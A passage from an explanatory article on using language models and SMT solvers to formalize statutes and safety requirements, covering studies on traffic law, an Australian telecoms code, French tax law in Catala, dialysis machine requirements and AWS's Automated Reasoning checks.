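The syntax checker can't find this conflict, because each sentence is well formed on its own. It does find smaller faults. For example, it rejected a sentence in a rule about giving way because the model wrote "on the main road" where its template required "at". The researchers also plan to test rules on small scenarios with known answers. A scenario with a car just past the line on amber would expose the conflict in Rule 175.

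Three reviewers who knew logic programming assessed translations of four rules, too few to estimate an error rate. By majority, they judged three translations, including that of Rule 175, faithful to the source and found no hallucinations, but they considered only one to be correct Logical English. The model had corrected neither of the two errors reported by the syntax checker. If the translation of Rule 175 contained the same conflict as the published example, the reviewers either overlooked it or took the priority for granted, as people do when they read the original.

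### Rules with priorities: an Australian telecoms code

Defeasible deontic logic has a way to write down the missing priority. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one, and "deontic" refers to obligations [O], permissions [P] and prohibitions [F]. In this logic, the part of Rule 175 about cars that have crossed the line looks like this:

- r1: light not green ⇒ [O] stop
- r2: light amber, line crossed ⇒ [P] not stop
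- r2 prevails over r1

The reasoner derives a duty to stop only if a rule for that duty applies and every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. For a car past the line on amber, r2 applies and prevails, so there is no duty to stop. If the light is red, r2 does not apply and the duty remains. Without the third line, the reasoner would derive neither conclusion for the car on amber.

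Horner and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on 22 passages about complaints from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which experts had already formalized as 52 rules. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on 44 other passages performed best overall. It wrote 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert rule, giving 80% precision and 69% recall. Without this training, GPT-4o reached 80.6% precision when it received all the passages at once, but it found only 29 of the 52 rules.

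In this comparison, the models made no mistakes in telling obligations from permissions. Omissions were a more serious problem. One output listed every condition under which a company may close a complaint but left out the general duty to keep complaints open, so its rules did not stop a company from closing any complaint it liked.

Errors in cross-references were less obvious. For the passage about closing complaints, the models created a condition meaning "the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)". When they formalized clause 8.2.1(c) itself, they did not use that condition, so no rule could make it true, and the permission looked correct but could never take effect. The models also invented several names for the same thing, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". As with the two relations for an employee's starting date, a rule that uses one name misses facts stored under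 the other. When the researchers supplied the names already in use, the models reused them more often, but frequently in the wrong places.

The study left out priorities between rules because the passages contained few of them, so it does not show whether the models could have added the third line for Rule 175. Like OntoAxiom, it counted justified additions as errors, including a rule about urgent complaints that the experts had omitted.

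Experts also differ. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalized the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed, even when judged by meaning. After the coders settled on common terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A model's score against one expert's version therefore partly measures whether it made the same choices as that expert. Horner and colleagues note that only courts can give an authentic interpretation, and only for provisions that come before them.

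### French tax law in Catala: valid code with wrong dates

Catala is a programming language for tax and benefits law. Its structure follows that of a statute, so a piece of code can be limited to certain dates or be an exception to another piece. Lawyers and programmers write the code together, provision by provision. They have to commit to one interpretation in each program, but the language helps them find gaps and contradictions.

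Lorenzo and colleagues collected published Catala translations of French rules on housing benefits, family allowances, inheritance and income tax. They used 416 provisions for training, 86 for adjusting the models and 89 for testing. Without examples, GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala for only 2.2% of the test provisions, probably because its training data contained almost no Catala. With 16 examples of similar provisions, it wrote valid code for 88.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the best of the models given further training, reached 93.3%.

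Valid code can still calculate the wrong benefit. For one rule about housing benefit, the experts' code stopped applying on 1 October 2023, but the Qwen model's code continued until 31 December, so it would have used an outdated amount for three months. In another case, the model made up an end date that the provision did not contain. A third output dropped an exception introduced by "sauf" ("except") and added a date condition that was not in the text.

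Lorenzo and colleagues measured how similar the generated code was to the experts' code, not whether it calculated the right amounts. The best model scored 61.2 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, which compares wording, structure and the flow of values. Such scores can be too low, because "up to 30 April" and "before 1 May" mean the same but are written differently, or too high, because a wrong year may change only a few characters. The researchers do not claim that the code is usable as it is, and suggest it as a draft for the lawyer and programmer to correct.

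The difference between valid syntax and correct meaning is easier to measure when a solver can compare formulas. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) measured it outside law, for requirements about the order of events. Of the formulas its system wrote, 93.7% had valid syntax but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. Two further automatic checks, for formulas that can never be true and formulas that are always true, caught few errors, and 86.2% of the output passed all three checks.

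A correct final answer does not show faithfulness either. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested five models on questions about real contracts. Asking the models to reason in formal logic improved their accuracy, but they misread formulas, added assumptions not in the contract, and sometimes gave a plausible answer without running the solver on the logic.

Even a comparison with reference formulas depends on the quality of the references. Saha and colleagues examined four common benchmarks for translating instructions into temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". They removed up to 48.43% of the entries after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. One ambiguous instruction told a robot to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The reference formula allowed the robot to visit the second place before the first, but Saha and colleagues argue that "first"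 rules this out. They also removed entries because of overlap with training data; in one benchmark, 76 of the 100 test items appeared there, so a system could have learned the answers.

### The round-trip check

Most statutes have no reference formula at all. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that does not need one. It has four steps:

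1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a new call, without the original rule, the model translates the formula back into English.
3. In another new call, the model translates this English sentence into a second formula.
4. An SMT solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it returns "unsat", the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

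The rule "A driver must stop at the crossing unless an officer waves the driver on" is correctly translated into a first formula: IF no officer waves the driver on, THEN the driver must stop. If the model translates this formula back as "A driver whom an officer waves on does not have to stop," the second formula is: IF an officer waves the driver on, THEN the driver does not have to stop. The solver finds a counterexample with no officer and no duty to stop. It contradicts the first formula but not the second, so the two are not equivalent and the rule fails.

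The counterexample doesn't show which translation was wrong. A language model therefore receives the original rule, both formulas and the English sentence, and compares them in order. The first formula matches the original rule, but the English sentence doesn't match the first formula because it no longer states when a driver must stop. The model stops comparing there and writes a short explanation that mentions only those two texts.

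Another call uses the explanation to correct the English sentence. The model then writes the second formula again and the solver repeats its comparison. If the fault had been in the first formula, the system would have redone both later translations as well. It makes up to three such repairs per rule.

The researchers tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. These are the shares of rules that passed:

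| Statutes | Translation and repair | Diagnosis | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

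GPT-5.2 was poor at locating faults. It attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules. Much of this came from the instruction to examine the steps in order. In a separate test without that instruction, the figures were only 9% and 16%. Restarting the whole process worked better than targeted repair with GPT-5.2's own diagnoses, but targeted repair worked clearly better with Claude's.

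For 26 of the rules, no repair method worked. Many of these rules had exceptions, which the models reversed, as in the officer example, or nested combinations of "and" and "or". Others had a numerical limit that depended on another condition, and the models often dropped that condition.

### When a misreading passes

A round trip can also preserve an error. Suppose the model overlooks "as nearly as practical" in the Texas lane rule, so its first formula makes every departure from the lane a violation, even steering safely around a fallen branch. It translates the formula into "A driver must stay entirely within a single lane", and that sentence back into the same formula. The solver returns "unsat" and the rule passes. The second and third translations were correct, but neither used the original rule, so they could not restore the missing words.

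The check also cannot be used to decide between the two readings in Hardin's case. The majority's formula translates into English as "A driver may not leave the lane unsafely", and translating that sentence back into logic gives the same formula. The dissent's formula can also come back unchanged, so both can pass even though they give opposite verdicts on her driving.

Amrollahi and colleagues looked for such errors by using a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. Before repair, it labelled the two unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that had passed and 24% of those that had failed. After repair, with each model making its own diagnoses, the figures were 15% and 31%. Repeated attempts to pass the check therefore did not visibly increase the share of bad translations among the rules that passed. But the small model is unreliable on legal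 text, so the 15% is not a reliable estimate of how many of those translations were wrong.

One of the researchers also read 25 rules and their formalizations without knowing the solver's result. Of the 14 formalizations that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor faults. So a failure is often a false alarm caused by a later translation. The sample was small, judged by one reader, and drawn only from Claude's translations. The researchers advise against using formalizations in safety-critical systems without an expert's review, even those that passed.

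### Missing vocabulary in driving law

The solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same names, so Amrollahi and colleagues gave the models a fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 terms. This avoids the problem in the telecoms code, where one condition had several names. But if the vocabulary lacks a term that a rule needs, the rule can pass the check because both formulas leave out the same thing.

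Saha and colleagues found that missing vocabulary was the main limit when they formalized Virginia's driving law. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first prepared a vocabulary of 352 terms for the language models that generated the formulas. Four runs of two models initially agreed on the meaning of only a quarter of the law's sections, which averaged 273 words. The researchers' system, NeuroSTAR, compares the competing formulas and finds sequences of events that some allow and others forbid. A language model judges each sequence against the law, and the generating models then revise their formulas.

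To test each final formula, a program produced one of the shortest sequences of events that violated it, and human reviewers decided whether that sequence also violated the law. It did for 89 of 106 sections. This test can expose a formula that forbids something legal, but it can easily miss one that forbids too little.

Virginia's section on aggressive driving, for example, includes speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The vocabulary had a single term for all of them, so the final formula meant only "never drive aggressively". Anything that violates the formula also violates the law, but the formula contains none of the conditions that define aggressive driving. An engineer testing a self-driving car for speeding or following too closely would have to go back to the statute.

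## Dialysis machines: auditing safety requirements with a solver

Unlike a court, which has to work with the words the legislature chose, engineers designing a medical device can rewrite an unclear requirement before anyone builds the machine, provided they notice it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, which combines a language model with an SMT solver to find requirements that are ambiguous, contradictory or without effect. Hall and Eiers tested it mainly on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine.

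A dialysis machine takes over part of the work of failed kidneys. It pumps the patient's blood through a filter called a dialyzer and back into the body. Waste passes from the blood through the filter's membrane into dialyzing fluid on the other side. The machine mixes this fluid from concentrates and purified water and usually warms it to 37°C. *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* (Mashkoor, 2016) describes the machine and its requirements as an exercise for researchers in formal methods. In a real machine, an error in the requirements could injure someone. For example, *Hemodiafiltration in Dialysis Practice* lists overheated fluid among the causes of hemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells, although this is rare with modern temperature control.

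### Four questions for the solver

A solver can reason about 64 requirements together only if they use the same terms, so Hall and Eiers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a fixed vocabulary of 85 variables. Some are true or false, such as whether an alarm is sounding, and others are numbers, such as the fluid's temperature. There were also background facts, such as that a flow rate is never negative. Claude translated all the requirements in one pass, and the solver Z3 accepted the resulting file on the first attempt.

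Of the 64 requirements, 39 are conditional, with the form IF p THEN q. For example, IF the fluid's temperature falls below 33°C during treatment, THEN the software must disconnect the dialyzer from the fluid and sound an alarm. The other 25 state something that must always hold, such as that the patient is connected to both blood lines or to neither.

VERIMED then runs four audits. In the formulas below, C stands for the background facts, and M for C together with all the requirements.

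| Audit | Formula for the solver | What "unsat" means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict each other |
| Vacuousness | C and p | The requirement's condition can never occur |
| Violatability | C and p and not q | No machine could break the requirement |
| Redundancy | (M without this requirement) and p and not q | The other requirements already enforce it |

For a requirement r without a condition, "not r" replaces "p and not q", and the vacuousness audit does not apply.

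The temperature alarm requirement would be vacuous if, under the background facts, the fluid were always at 35°C or above. In the violatability audit, the solver should return "sat" with an example of a violation, such as fluid at 32°C and no alarm. If it returned "unsat", the requirement would add nothing to the background facts. In the redundancy audit, the solver again looks for a violation but also applies the other 63 requirements. If no violation is possible, those requirements already guarantee the alarm or rule out fluid below 33°C.

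The 64 requirements were consistent, none was vacuous, and all could be violated. Two were redundant.

### Two alarms that could never sound

One of the redundant requirements is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure, measured where blood returns to the patient, falls below its lower limit. Another requirement is that the venous pressure must stay at least 22.5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) away from that limit at all times. If it does, the pressure can never fall below the limit and trigger the alarm.

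In Mashkoor's description, the 22.5 mmHg restricts how the machine sets the lower limit. Every five minutes, the machine moves the limit up to 2.5 mmHg closer to the patient's actual pressure, but never closer than 22.5 mmHg. The pressure can still drop suddenly, and the alarm is meant to detect this. The formula written from the sentence restricted the pressure itself, so it ruled out such a drop.

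The other redundant requirement became redundant in a similar way. Under it, the machine must separate the dialyzer from the fluid when the fluid's electrical conductivity, which shows whether the mixture is right, goes outside its limits. Another requirement is that the conductivity stay within 12.5 to 16.0 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). Mashkoor gives this as the range that staff can set before treatment. A mixing fault could take the fluid outside that range, but the formula rules this out.

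An engineer who took "redundant" to mean "unnecessary" might delete both safeguards. Hall and Eiers advise rechecking the requirements instead, because the other requirement in the pair may be too strong. In these two cases it almost certainly is, so the audit was useful even though it flagged the wrong requirement in each pair.

### Consistent and unsafe

The consistency audit asks for much less than its name suggests. It passes if the solver finds a single state of the machine in which every requirement holds. Hall and Eiers tested what this is worth by planting defects. For each of the 64 requirements they wrote a faulty version by hand, with a changed limit, a weakened condition or a wrong action, and put it in place of the original. One of the faulty versions reversed the temperature alarm:

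- Original: IF the temperature is below 33°C, THEN disconnect the dialyzer and sound the alarm.
- Reversed: IF the temperature is below 33°C, THEN keep the dialyzer connected and the alarm silent.

At 37°C the condition is false, so both versions of the requirement are true whatever the machine does. The set therefore passes the consistency check with either version, because the solver can return a state with fluid at 37°C. It would pass even with both versions included, although no machine could obey both with fluid at 32°C. All 64 defective sets were consistent.

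The coding tool Kiro uses a stronger test than VERIMED. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives the example of a shop whose software must put every order for an unavailable item on backorder and must never put any order on backorder. These two rules pass all four of VERIMED's audits. They are consistent because both can hold if no one orders an unavailable item. Each rule's condition can occur, and each rule can be broken and does not follow from the other. Kiro has the solver check whether a rule's condition (p) can be true while all the rules (M) hold, using the formula "M and p". For the backorder rule the answer is "unsat", and the solver identifies the two rules responsible.

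The same formula would expose the conflict in a set that contained both versions of the temperature alarm, and would also flag the low-pressure alarm whose condition can never occur. But if the reversed version is the only requirement about cold fluid, "M and p" is satisfiable, because the fluid can be at 32°C with the dialyzer connected and the alarm silent, as the requirement specifies. Nothing in the set shows that this would be dangerous for a patient.

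VERIMED found 63 of the 64 planted defects by comparing each faulty formula with the original. The solver looks for a state that one formula allows and the other forbids. For the reversed alarm, it can return fluid at 32°C with the alarm sounding. It missed a wrong value in one requirement whose original and faulty versions were the same when expressed in the 85-variable vocabulary. In an earlier test, the comparison found 249 of 256 altered requirements, which were modelled on the kinds of fault reported to the US Food and Drug Administration.

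These high rates depend on having a correct original. They show that the method would be good at catching mistakes when somebody edits an approved specification, such as when an agency changes an income limit. When a model translates a document for the first time, there is no earlier formula to compare with, and a wrong translation would become the standard for judging later ones.

Proofs about finished programs have the same weakness. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because nothing in an empty list is out of order, and a verifier will prove it correct. The paper's benchmark includes 182 programs whose formal specifications do not match their English descriptions, and the verifier accepted all of them.

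### Five translations of one sentence

Hall and Eiers first ran a round-trip check, like the one for Texas statutes, on the 64 requirements, and all 64 passed. To find ambiguity, they then had Claude translate each requirement five times independently, with a setting that makes the output vary more. The solver compared every pair of translations, and VERIMED flagged a requirement if any two translations gave different results for some state of the machine.

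One of the flagged requirements reads "The DF temperature parameter must be within 33 to 40°C", where DF is the dialyzing fluid. Hall and Eiers use it to illustrate how translations can differ at the ends of the range:

| Translation | 33°C | 37°C | 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 < t < 40 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 33 ≤ t ≤ 40 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 33 < t ≤ 40 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

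Every temperature that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, but 33°C satisfies the second and not the first or third. The first and third formulas differ at 40°C. The model receives these two temperatures and rewrites the sentence to make clear whether each is allowed. The new version requires the temperature setting to be within 33 to 40°C "inclusive". Five new translations of this sentence agreed.

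The round-trip check could not have revealed the problem, because any of the three formulas can pass it, just as both readings of the Texas lane rule can. Hall and Eiers also measured how similar the reconstructed sentences were to the originals and found an average of 96.2%, but adding one word such as "inclusive" hardly changes a score like that.

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and none after clarification. One of the best finds concerns air bubbles, which the machine must detect before blood returns to the patient. The limit is 0.2 mL of air when blood flows at "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL at "200 to 400 mL/min". The overlap is easy to miss, but a programmer has to decide which limit applies at exactly 200. The clarified text assigns 200 to the first range, the more cautious choice. If both ranges included 200, the limit at that flow would have to be both 0.2 and 0.3 mL, yet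 the consistency audit would still pass because the requirements could all be met at another flow, such as 100 mL/min.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that language models asked whether a requirement is ambiguous flagged clear requirements about as often as ambiguous ones, with a precision of around 50%. A disagreement between formulas is at least easy to inspect, since an engineer can look at the temperature or flow at which they give different results. But Hall and Eiers had no expert list of the ambiguous requirements, so the precision and recall of their method are unknown. Some of the 12 look harmless. In one, the rewriting did little more than change "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode", so the translations may have differed because of the new wording and not because the original requirement was ambiguous.

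The method can also miss ambiguity. If a model takes the less common reading of a sentence one time in ten, all five translations will follow the common reading 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If it never takes the less common reading, more translations won't reveal the ambiguity, even though a nurse or an engineer might read the sentence that way. All five translations came from the same model, so they were likely to favor the same readings.

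### What the clarifications changed

Five translations of a sufficiently precise sentence will match even if the sentence is wrong. Three of the twelve clarifications changed what the machine has to do.

The first concerns bypass mode, in which the fluid flows past the dialyzer to the drain and treatment pauses. The original requirement puts the machine into bypass when the temperature is outside "permissible limits", which it doesn't define. The clarified version sets the limits at 33°C and 40°C. These match the range that staff can set, while the alarm for hot fluid in Mashkoor's list applies only above 41°C. Under the new wording, a machine properly set to 40°C would interrupt treatment whenever the fluid became slightly warmer. An engineer might have good reasons to choose 40, but here a language model supplied the number, and the translations then used it consistently.

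In the second case, the clarified requirement dropped one of the two ways to deliver heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The original has the pump deliver the drug "at the set rate or set volume", and the clarified text has it deliver "exactly the set rate". Mashkoor's machine can give heparin continuously at a rate in millilitres per hour, or as a single extra dose of a set volume when there is a risk of clotting. Software built to the clarified sentence might not allow the extra dose.

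The third is about the end of treatment, when the pump returns the remaining blood to the patient. In the original, the pump "stops automatically after 400 mL". The clarified version adds that it remains stopped once it has returned 400 mL or more. But in Mashkoor's description, staff can press the start button to return another 400 mL, which would break the new requirement unless the count restarted from zero.

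The solver can't detect any of these changes, because all five formulas are equivalent after each one. Hall and Eiers's VERIMED shows the final wording to the user, who can edit it. A user who sees only a clear, sensible sentence may well approve it, so the original should appear next to it, along with the states on which the translations disagreed.

Kiro puts the question to the user before it changes the text. It also translates each requirement several times and has a solver group the results by meaning. If nearly all the results agree, Kiro uses the majority's formula. If they differ widely, it treats the translation as unreliable, and the sentence has to be reworded. If a few meanings dominate, the user gets a question with two possible answers. For a rule that software must "remove the record" of a property, Kiro offers two readings: the record disappears entirely, or it remains stored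 but hidden. Its developers write that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. But users may also let a language model choose the answer, and that choice has no better basis than in VERIMED.

### Repair with counterexamples

The finished formulas can also be used to check answers. Hall and Eiers prepared 65 questions, each describing a state of the machine and asking what it must do. In 21 of them, the machine doesn't have to do anything. In one of the others, the fluid is at 43°C during treatment, and the machine must disconnect the dialyzer, go into bypass and sound an alarm. Claude had to mark every relevant action as true or false.

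To check an answer a in a situation s, the solver looks for a state that satisfies "M and s and not a". If there is none, the requirements entail the answer and VERIMED accepts it. Suppose Claude chooses the alarm and the disconnection for the question about 43°C but marks bypass as false. The solver finds a state that satisfies all the requirements with the fluid at 43°C and bypass on, which contradicts the answer. Claude then gets up to five chances to correct it. The four versions of the experiment differed only in what Claude learned after a rejection:

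| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| The requirements it violated and a counterexample | 98.5% |

On the first attempt, the solver accepted between 46% and 54% of the answers from each of the four versions. When given counterexamples, Claude corrected 34 of the 35 answers that the solver had rejected. Simply asking for another attempt hardly helped.

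Part of the reason may be how much the counterexample reveals. The message lists the values in the solver's state and where they conflict with Claude's answer. If the answer consists of true-or-false fields, this list nearly identifies the fields to change. Two other experiments support this explanation. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gave language models up to three attempts to repair each of 500 faulty translations of English sentences into logic. The models repaired 4.8% when told only to try again, 22.8% with a short diagnosis, and 62.6% with the full formulas for possible readings of the sentence. Adding counterexamples to those formulas brought no further gain (61.6%). *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two small models on 50 text-based games. Feedback that included the permitted alternatives raised the success rate by 42 and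 44 percentage points, while the location of the mistake and the faulty value alone made little difference.

Hall and Eiers count an answer as correct if it follows from a specification that Claude wrote. The 98.5% is therefore the share of answers that agree with the formulas, and it could be just as high if some of the formulas were wrong. For example, if the formula for bypass has 40°C where the manufacturer intended 41°C, and a question puts the fluid at 40.5°C, Claude might first answer correctly that no bypass is necessary. The solver would reject this answer and return a counterexample, and Claude would very probably change it to a wrong one. Improving the repair step would make the answers reproduce such errors more consistently.

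The solver would also pass every answer if a question described a situation that contradicts the formulas, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, the formulas require the fluid's conductivity to stay between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. If a question described a fault in which it reached 17, the solver would return "unsat" whether Claude answered "sound the alarm" or "do nothing". Staff would want to ask about such faults, so a system like this has to check first that the situation is possible under its formulas, and treat a contradiction as a fault in the specification.

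### Requirements about time

VERIMED's formulas describe the machine at one moment, but many of its requirements describe a sequence of events. During treatment, for example, the software must stop the pump if it detects no blood flow for more than 120 seconds. An engineer can add a variable for the number of seconds without flow, and the solver can then confirm that the pump is off at 121 seconds. It cannot confirm that the pump stays off afterwards, because no formula connects one moment with the next. Hall and Eiers acknowledge this limitation, which can distort a requirement's meaning. In the clarified requirement about returning 400 mL of blood, "remains stopped" became a statement about whether the pump is running now.

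Temporal logic, which the researchers used for Virginia's driving law, can express such sequences, but it is hard for models to write. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, tested a system called ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements, 121 of them for a medical ventilator, and compared its formulas with ones that experts considered plausible. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, could propose up to 1,000 formulas for each requirement, but for 31 of the 218, none was plausible. Comparing translations doesn't help in such cases, because all of them are wrong even if they agree.

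To choose among the proposals, ARTEMIS shows the user short sequences of events, and the user judges whether the system may behave that way. For example, one formula might let the dialysis pump restart after it has returned 400 mL, while another forbids this. A dialysis nurse could judge the sequence "400 mL returned, pump stops, nurse presses start, pump runs" without reading any logic, and the answer would rule out one of the two formulas. ARTEMIS picks each sequence so that the answer eliminates about half of the remaining formulas. In the tests it needed at most 11 questions per requirement, compared with up to 93 for an earlier method. The answers in these tests came from a program that used an expert's formula, so the tests do not show how often real users would answer wrongly.

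### Faithfulness and expert review

Hall and Eiers write that they have no direct measure of whether a formula means what its author intended. Their indirect measures are the audits, the round trip, the planted defects and the agreement between translations, and a formula can pass some of these and still be wrong. For example, the formulas for venous pressure and conductivity are wrong, even though both belong to the set in which every requirement passed the round trip.

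Comparing the formula with the original English comes closer to what is needed. Amster and colleagues have one language model describe the formula in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare this description with the requirement. For the bypass rule, the description would mention 40°C and the original requirement would not, so the second model could detect the difference. On program specifications with known faults, the method correctly identified an average of 93.1% of the matching and mismatched pairs, compared with 84.0% for a single model that saw the requirement and the formula together. Stronger second models gained less from the separation, and the strongest one tested gained almost nothing. Even at 93.1%, a few of 64 requirements would probably get the wrong verdict.

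Hall and Eiers also ran the round-trip check on 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Of these, 135 passed at once and the other nine passed after one repair. Both machines deliver fluids to patients, and the researchers do not claim that the results carry over to other kinds of device. Industrial requirements documents for medical software are often ten times as long, and the number of pairs of requirements that could conflict grows roughly with the square of the length. A solver is therefore more valuable for longer documents, but its reviewers also have more findings to read.

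They advise against using the results in safety-critical systems without independent expert review. For the dialysis machine, the reviewer would need to know how the machine works and what happens to patients when it fails. A specialist in logic could confirm that the low-pressure alarm is redundant, but seeing that the pressure can drop anyway takes knowledge of dialysis.

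## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: what "99%" means

Automated Reasoning checks is a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells it to companies in regulated fields such as finance and health care, where a chatbot that promises a customer too much can cause legal trouble. Like the dialysis audit, it combines language models with an SMT solver, but it has to translate and check every new answer rather than audit a single document.

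AWS has made strong claims for Automated Reasoning checks. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) describes automated reasoning tools as "not guessing or predicting accuracy". In the full launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

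The developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, first published their own test results in November 2025, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. In these tests, the strictest setting approved 14.9% of the correct answers and reached the right decision about 42% of the time. The paper's figure above 99% is the soundness rate, which is a different measure.

### From a policy document to logical rules

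In the first of the service's two stages, a program splits the company's policy into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. If the model writes a rule with faulty syntax, it gets the error message and tries again. The program then combines the results and merges variables that are close in meaning. Merging addresses the problem in the Australian telecoms code, where one condition had several names. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

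AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule: IF an employee is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months, THEN the employee is eligible for parental leave. Each variable has a description in ordinary English. The description for length of service includes an instruction for the language models to convert "2 years" to 24 months. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

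The company's experts can then vet the rules. A program warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules. It also displays each rule in English, using fixed templates instead of a language model, so the display can't introduce a hallucination. The solver generates situations that the rules allow, and the experts judge whether each one should be possible. They can save their tests and rerun them after a change, as with Rosa's income limit.

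Formalizing the policy in advance gives people time to correct it. When the models in *Know Your Limits* had to write a complete solver program for each legal question, Claude's final answers were wrong in 25.5% of cases and Llama's in 63.2%. Nobody could have vetted the rules before use, because the models wrote new ones every time.

### From an answer to a verdict

In the second stage, language models translate a user's question and the chatbot's answer into premises, which describe the situation, and a conclusion. Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers "Yes". The premises are that the employee is full-time and has worked there for 18 months, and the conclusion is that the employee is eligible for parental leave. The solver then checks the premises and conclusion against the policy and returns a verdict.

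| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the premises entail the conclusion | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible" |
| Invalid | The policy and the premises entail the opposite | Full-time, 18 months: "You are not eligible" |
| Satisfiable | They entail neither | Full-time, length of service unknown: "You are eligible" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | An employee who is both full-time and part-time, if the policy excludes this |
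| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree | "Can they take leave?", with no hint who "they" are |

Two more verdicts cover text that is too complex and text that the models cannot express in the policy's variables. The solver checks for impossible premises before it checks the conclusion. Without this step, contradictory premises would make every conclusion valid. VERIMED's check on answers about the dialysis machine has this gap.

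AWS advises companies to send valid answers to the customer and to rewrite or block invalid ones. For a satisfiable answer, it suggests adding the missing condition, asking the customer about it or including a warning. The service doesn't block answers itself, so the company's software has to act on the verdict. If an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict applies to the whole answer.

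A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the verdict may be "valid". The service will probably list the phrase as untranslated, but a company whose software reads only the verdict will miss this warning.

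A correct answer can also fail validation because the policy omits a rule. Suppose an employee with three months' service asks about parental leave and the chatbot answers "No". Most readers of the handbook would agree. But AWS's example rule defines who is eligible without excluding anyone else, so the solver returns "satisfiable". To get a valid verdict, somebody has to add a second rule that all other employees are ineligible.

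### Admission to the park

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission policy. The regular fee is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing charge. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each but cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

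A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| Fee with the processing charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Remainder paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
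| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with 15 credits she can get in. Five or ten credits would not help, because they would bring the total to $39.74 or $37.54.

An and colleagues asked two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, to judge the chatbot's answer, and both accepted it. Both models correctly calculated $35.75, then dismissed credits because the discount was smaller, without working out the price with credits. A current model might well do that calculation, but one that skipped it would sound just as convincing.

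The service returned "satisfiable", with one case where the visitor gets in and one where she doesn't, so the chatbot's answer did not pass. But the opposite answer, "Yes, you can visit", would get the same verdict, because she cannot get in if she buys no credits. In ordinary English, "can" means there is some way to do it, but the service uses formulas without "there is" or "for all", so a "Yes" fails unless it mentions the credits.

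The result also depends on how the first stage formalized the tax. The model taxes what the visitor spends, $32.125. If the park taxed the full fee of $38.125 instead, the same 15 credits would bring her total to $35.94, over her budget. "Final expense" could mean either amount, and the solver can't determine which one the park intends.

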